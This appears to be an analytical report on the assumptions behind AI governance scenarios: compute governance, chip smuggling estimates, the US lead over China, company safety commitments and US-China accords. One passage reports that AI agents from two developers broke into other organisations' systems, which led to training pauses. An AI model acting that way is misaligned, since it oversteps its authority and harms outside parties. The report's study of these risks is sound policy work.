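### Why is the evidence so thin?

There are very few cases against which to check assumptions about governance and rivalry between states. Only one pair of states is competing at the frontier, and no treaty has capped AI training. For training compute, by contrast, analysts can fit a trend to data from many models.

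Historical analogies fill the gap poorly. CFG itself warns that the pace of AI and the uncertainty of geopolitics limit their use. People often compare AI chips with nuclear material, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) includes an appendix on compute and uranium. Both are physical goods with concentrated supply chains. But physics roughly fixes how much uranium a bomb needs, while the compute needed for a given AI ability falls every year. The same chips can also be used to train a dangerous model or to run a film recommendation system, which makes it harder to decide what inspectors should look for.

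Policy also responds to the events a scenario describes. In autumn 2026 press reports questioned Nvidia's links with Megaspeed, a Singapore company that runs data centres in Malaysia and had bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years. Megaspeed denies diverting chips to China. According to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive resigned on 12 November, and four days later the US Commerce Department issued a rule on renting advanced chips abroad. The scandal may only have hastened a rule that officials were already preparing. Chinese companies expected one, since they had been trying to book overseas capacity before it arrived.

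When incidents prompt new laws, the effect of those laws is hard to infer from events. In an invented example, a serious AI incident has a 50 percent chance of happening by 2030, and a government passes a strict law in 60 percent of the futures with an incident and 10 percent of those without. Incidents then occur in 86 percent of the futures with a strict law and 31 percent of the others, so strict laws would look harmful even if they prevented every later incident. A scenario writer can avoid some of this confusion by assuming that governments respond to events, for example by passing a law within a year of a deadly attack, instead of giving governance a fixed score from the start.

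GO-Science avoids part of this problem by leaving British policy out of its scenarios while keeping the behaviour of other governments in. This suits a country that buys most of its frontier AI from abroad. An American office could not copy the method so easily, because a future without new American policy would lack the rules that help decide where chips go. Even for Britain, the method produces scenarios in which ministers watch serious harm develop and do nothing, which is useful as a baseline but not a likely future.

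### What makes compute governable?

People can copy data, algorithms and trained models almost for free, whereas chips are physical objects. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is therefore the best place to intervene, and they point to four properties. It is detectable, because large-scale training needs thousands of chips and a lot of power. It is excludable, because suppliers can withhold chips. It is quantifiable, because operations can be counted and reported. Its supply chain is concentrated, because a few companies dominate chip design, fabrication and the production of the machines that print the circuits. Governments could use these properties to see who is developing what, steer capacity towards some uses, and stop developers who break the rules.

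They published this in February 2024, before most of the known smuggling, so later events are a reasonable test.

The assumption of **detectability** is well supported for large sites. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an estimate that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. Five American companies held about 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so a regulator would have few owners to watch. Chips in transit are much harder to track. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a gap that was noticed only after the servers had been shipped.

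The assumption of **excludability** has held up less well. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the central estimate, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute and added a little over half to what it had bought legally or made itself. World chip supply, which grows 2.5-fold a year, takes nearly six months to grow by the same proportion.

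Epoch AI reached this figure using two methods. One started with indictments and press investigations, which together allege the diversion of about 282,000 H100 equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. The other multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the volume each might handle. The medians were 530,000 and 700,000.

The agreement between the two methods is weaker support than it seems, because both use some of the same press reports. The share of smuggling that is detected is also close to a guess. Epoch AI uses a median of 25 percent, influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. It gives the range as 10 to 80 percent in its main text but 10 to 60 percent in a note. If all the allegations were true, lowering the detection rate from 80 to 10 percent would raise the estimate from about 350,000 smuggled H100 equivalents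 to 2.8 million.

The other published estimates are not independent either. CNAS (2025) gives a median estimate of around 140,000 chips for 2024. An analyst at ChinaTalk projected that figure forward to get 452,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's grey-market model borrows from CNAS's. All three support the claim that the leak is large, but none supports a particular number.

Chinese companies could also rent access to chips instead of smuggling them. Until November 2026, American controls mostly applied to shipments of chips rather than to remote use of them, so a Chinese company could generally use a data centre in Southeast Asia. The new rule requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre that will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold applies to a single data centre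 or to several that are linked, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). As described, it seems to let a customer rent just under the limit at several unlinked sites. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule also requires licences for shipments to the United Arab Emirates and, with an exception for American companies, to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. The rule is far too recent for anyone to know whether it works.

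**Quantifiability** allows such a rule to have a threshold. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the limit of 12 million units of "total processing performance" equals about 750 H100s. If each chip does 10^15 operations a second and works at 40 percent of its capacity, 750 of them can do about 10^25 FLOP in a year, a fiftieth of the largest known training run. But if algorithmic efficiency triples every year, then after about three and a half years the same chips could match that run with a year of computing. Officials can therefore count operations exactly and still lose track of what those operations can achieve. DeepSeek's low-cost model had already illustrated this in January 2025, and Sastry and colleagues list algorithmic progress among the limits of their proposal.

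The assumption of **concentrated supply** has held up best. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. David Feith, an advocate of chip controls, cites a lower estimate of 1 to 2 percent of American production, and says Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's. But a dominant supplier also has a lot to lose from government rules and can lobby against them, and Nvidia opposed the November rule.

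Once somebody has published a model's weights, a chip ban can limit how many copies people run but not who has the model. The US government tried to control certain model weights directly in the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, but has since dropped the attempt. Sastry and colleagues also acknowledge that some small specialised models could be dangerous without needing much compute. Controlling compute is therefore a good way to influence who can build the largest models first, but it has little effect on who has similar abilities a year or two later.

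### How far ahead is the United States?

China's share of the world's AI compute depends on what one counts:

| What counts as China's | Share |
|---|---|
| Leading chips that Chinese companies own, without smuggled ones | Just over 5 percent |
| Chips that have ended up in China since 2022, including its own | About 10 percent |
| Everything Chinese users can reach, including smuggled and rented chips | About 14 percent (9 to 24) |

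The lowest figure is from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, and the middle one is from its customs data. The highest comes from dividing the 2.8 million H100 equivalents in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* by a world total of 20 million. All three can be correct, but the broadest definition is the most useful for a scenario about which country can train the best model, because rented chips train a model just as well as owned ones.

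Turning a gap in compute into a lead in time takes more assumptions. If both countries have equally good algorithms and put the same share of their chips into their largest training runs, the country with r times less compute trails by

t = ln r / ln g years,

where g is the yearly growth in effective compute. The customs data put 72 percent of compute in the United States and 10 percent in China, so r is 7.2. If compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms stand still, the lag is 1.2 years. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, g is 15 and the lag is about nine months. The same stock of chips thus puts the American lead on either side of CFG's one-year line.

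The lead looks smaller when judged by released models. China now leads in open-weight systems, according to GO-Science, and the best open-weight models trail closed ones by about three months on benchmarks. That figure covers only released models, so the real gap is probably larger. Most of these estimates are still under a year. CFG's assumption of a narrow lead is defensible for late 2026, though nobody has measured the lead.

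The chip gap could still widen. Epoch AI estimates that without foreign memory chips, Huawei's output could fall to around 1 percent of Nvidia's by 2028. But American policy could narrow the gap again. The US allows sales of Nvidia's older H200 chip to China under licence. *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, an article on the news aggregator HeadTopics, reports that Trump suggested also allowing the newer Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. If that is the real policy, a scenario for 2030 should assume that China can buy chips some years behind the best, including some that are banned now.

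### Did commitments hold in 2026?

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to how dangerous its models are. In earlier versions, Anthropic had promised to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, Semafor reported, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. CFG was unsure in 2025 whether crossing a threshold in such a policy would really stop a company, and this change shows that the doubt was reasonable. Anthropic changed its promise openly instead of breaking it, but either way, a planner could no longer rely on that promise in a scenario for 2030.

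Yet both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some work on their own initiative a few months later, after their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. OpenAI announced in August that it had stopped one kind of training for two weeks, and in September it announced a much broader halt for its most capable models. Anthropic suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. The pauses are decent evidence that a leading developer will stop for weeks when it has just lost control of its own tests. They provide little evidence about whether it would stop for a year, or while a close rival kept working.

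The White House chose a voluntary arrangement, the one-page Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's term for AI), which six companies signed on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists its four layers: internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and a committee of independent directors. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) points out that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism and does not appear to cover the rest of the industry.

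The accord has become easier to check since then. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to hire an auditor by the end of 2026 and said they would "aim" to have the board committee meet by 31 January 2027. In February, outsiders should be able to find out whether the auditors and committees exist, but it will take longer to learn whether an auditor can stop a release that the company wants.

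The text of a law can be an equally poor guide to what happens. A scenario written in January 2025 could have assumed worldwide licensing of advanced chips, based on the new AI Diffusion Rule. Officials never enforced that rule, and the November 2026 rule formally rescinded it. The European Commission gained powers in August 2026 to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, but shortly before then the EU had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses until December 2027 and August 2028. New York's RAISE Act, which regulates frontier developers, takes effect only in January 2027. A White House framework to override state AI laws would threaten those of New York and Illinois, but it was still a proposal in July, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), a machine-written summary.

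Existing laws may affect AI companies sooner than a new AI act, so scenario writers who look only for new legislation could miss the first real penalty. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is investigating several leading AI companies, and the law firm Baker Botts expects it to compel testimony and documents. The administration's new Super Intelligence Force is also considering how existing liability laws apply to AI.

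### Are Washington and Beijing cooperating?

Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that the US and China agreed in late September to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. On 20 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

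Most of the work on both arrangements remains to be done. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then need to agree on which ones to share. The military understanding, as Bessent described it, covers "major" operations and does not address smaller ones. Outsiders would also struggle to verify whether a person or an AI made a decision inside a command centre.

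None of this counts under CFG's test, which requires a binding framework among at least 20 countries, with limits on development. Such a framework looks remote, because Trump used the November summit in Shenzhen to oppose global AI rules while Xi called for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). GO-Science's five-point axis can register a small step, but it puts rivalry at one end and cooperation at the other, which makes it hard to record both at once. In one week of November, the United States tightened its chip controls against China and announced a military understanding with it. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes the same mixture of warmth and unresolved disputes. CFG's separate parameters for rivalry and agreement can record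 both, although its rivalry test also requires a motive. Analysts can check whether a government has spent $10 billion on an AI project, but they have to judge whether it did so to gain a decisive advantage.

### What do policies change?

Few studies estimate how a policy affects AI progress, and even fewer estimate how it affects risk. Epoch AI's work on Huawei comes closest. It models how much AI compute Huawei can produce while export controls limit its access to foreign technology, and projects under 4 percent of Nvidia's output in 2026 and perhaps 1 percent in 2028.

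That estimate describes China's position under the controls, not how much the controls contributed to it. Without them, Chinese companies would have bought more Nvidia chips, but a lack of money might still have kept them from catching up. China's six leading AI firms earn only about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. The controls may also have encouraged China to build its own industry. Bessent reported a "paucity" of Chinese orders for the H200 and attributed it to that effort, though he has an interest in presenting the policy as firm and China as far behind.

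Even with a good estimate of lost chips, researchers would still need to estimate how the loss affects the abilities of Chinese models, and how those abilities affect the chance of a disaster. The second estimate is harder because slower Chinese progress could give American developers time for safety work, or it could persuade Beijing that it must race.

Scenario writers have to rely on risk ratings from experts with a stake in the debate. Barnett and Scher (2025) compare four futures in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to dangerous AI development.

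| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful order that becomes permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The world builds the means to stop AI development, then halts it | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| The US government races to build advanced AI and control it worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Governments interfere little, as now | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| States slow each other down by threatening sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

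The ratings rest on the paper's own analysis, not on a model or survey. They also apply to each future once the world has reached it, and don't include the chance of reaching it. Suppose a successful halt would leave a 5 percent risk of catastrophe, light regulation would leave a 40 percent risk, and a failed attempt at a halt would lead back to light regulation. If an attempt has a 60 percent chance of success, making it cuts the risk to 19 percent. If the chance is 10 percent, the risk falls only to 36.5 percent.

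### Does competition override governance?

Much of the disagreement about whether governance matters concerns that chance of success. Barnett and Scher think humanity's survival depends on how governments respond, because they expect developers to build superhuman systems before anyone knows how to control them. They add that a state able to halt AI would also be better able to deal with terrorism and other threats, so even people who doubt their view of alignment have a reason to build that ability. The physical facts give them some support, since only a few companies make the chips, the largest data centres are hard to hide, and developers have shown that they can stop a training run.

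People who think competition will prevail can accept all of that and still expect no halt, because in their view every actor is willing to stop, but only if the others do too. Anthropic now makes its willingness to pause depend on its lead. Bessent calls the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argued in remarks reported by VOA that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which leaves little room for a deal.

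Events in 2026 support the second group's view on safety rules but not on governance as a whole. The US government brought a binding and intrusive rule on chips into force three days after announcing it, because the rule served the rivalry with China, but left the safety of American models to a voluntary accord. Rivalry therefore seems to determine which policies governments adopt, and a scenario with intense competition should include strong export controls and weak safety law rather than no regulation at all. A serious enough accident could change these priorities, since both governments have reason to fear one, but how serious it would have to be is a matter of opinion.

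### What supports each assumption about governance?

| Assumption | Support |
|---|---|
| China has 5 to 14 percent of the world's AI compute | Modelled from sales, customs data and reports of smuggling |
| Smugglers brought in about 660,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025 | Modelled, with a judged detection rate |
| Chip controls hold back Chinese AI | Modelled for chip production; judged for the abilities of models |
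| The US leads China by less than a year | Judged, from benchmarks and chip stocks that give different answers |
| Companies will pause when their safeguards fail | Observed for weeks at a time; judged for anything longer |
| Governments will enforce AI laws against leading developers | Judged |
| At least 20 countries sign a binding limit on AI development | Stipulated by CFG |
| The UK government makes no new intervention | Stipulated by GO-Science, so that departments can test their own |
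| A halt would greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe | Judged |
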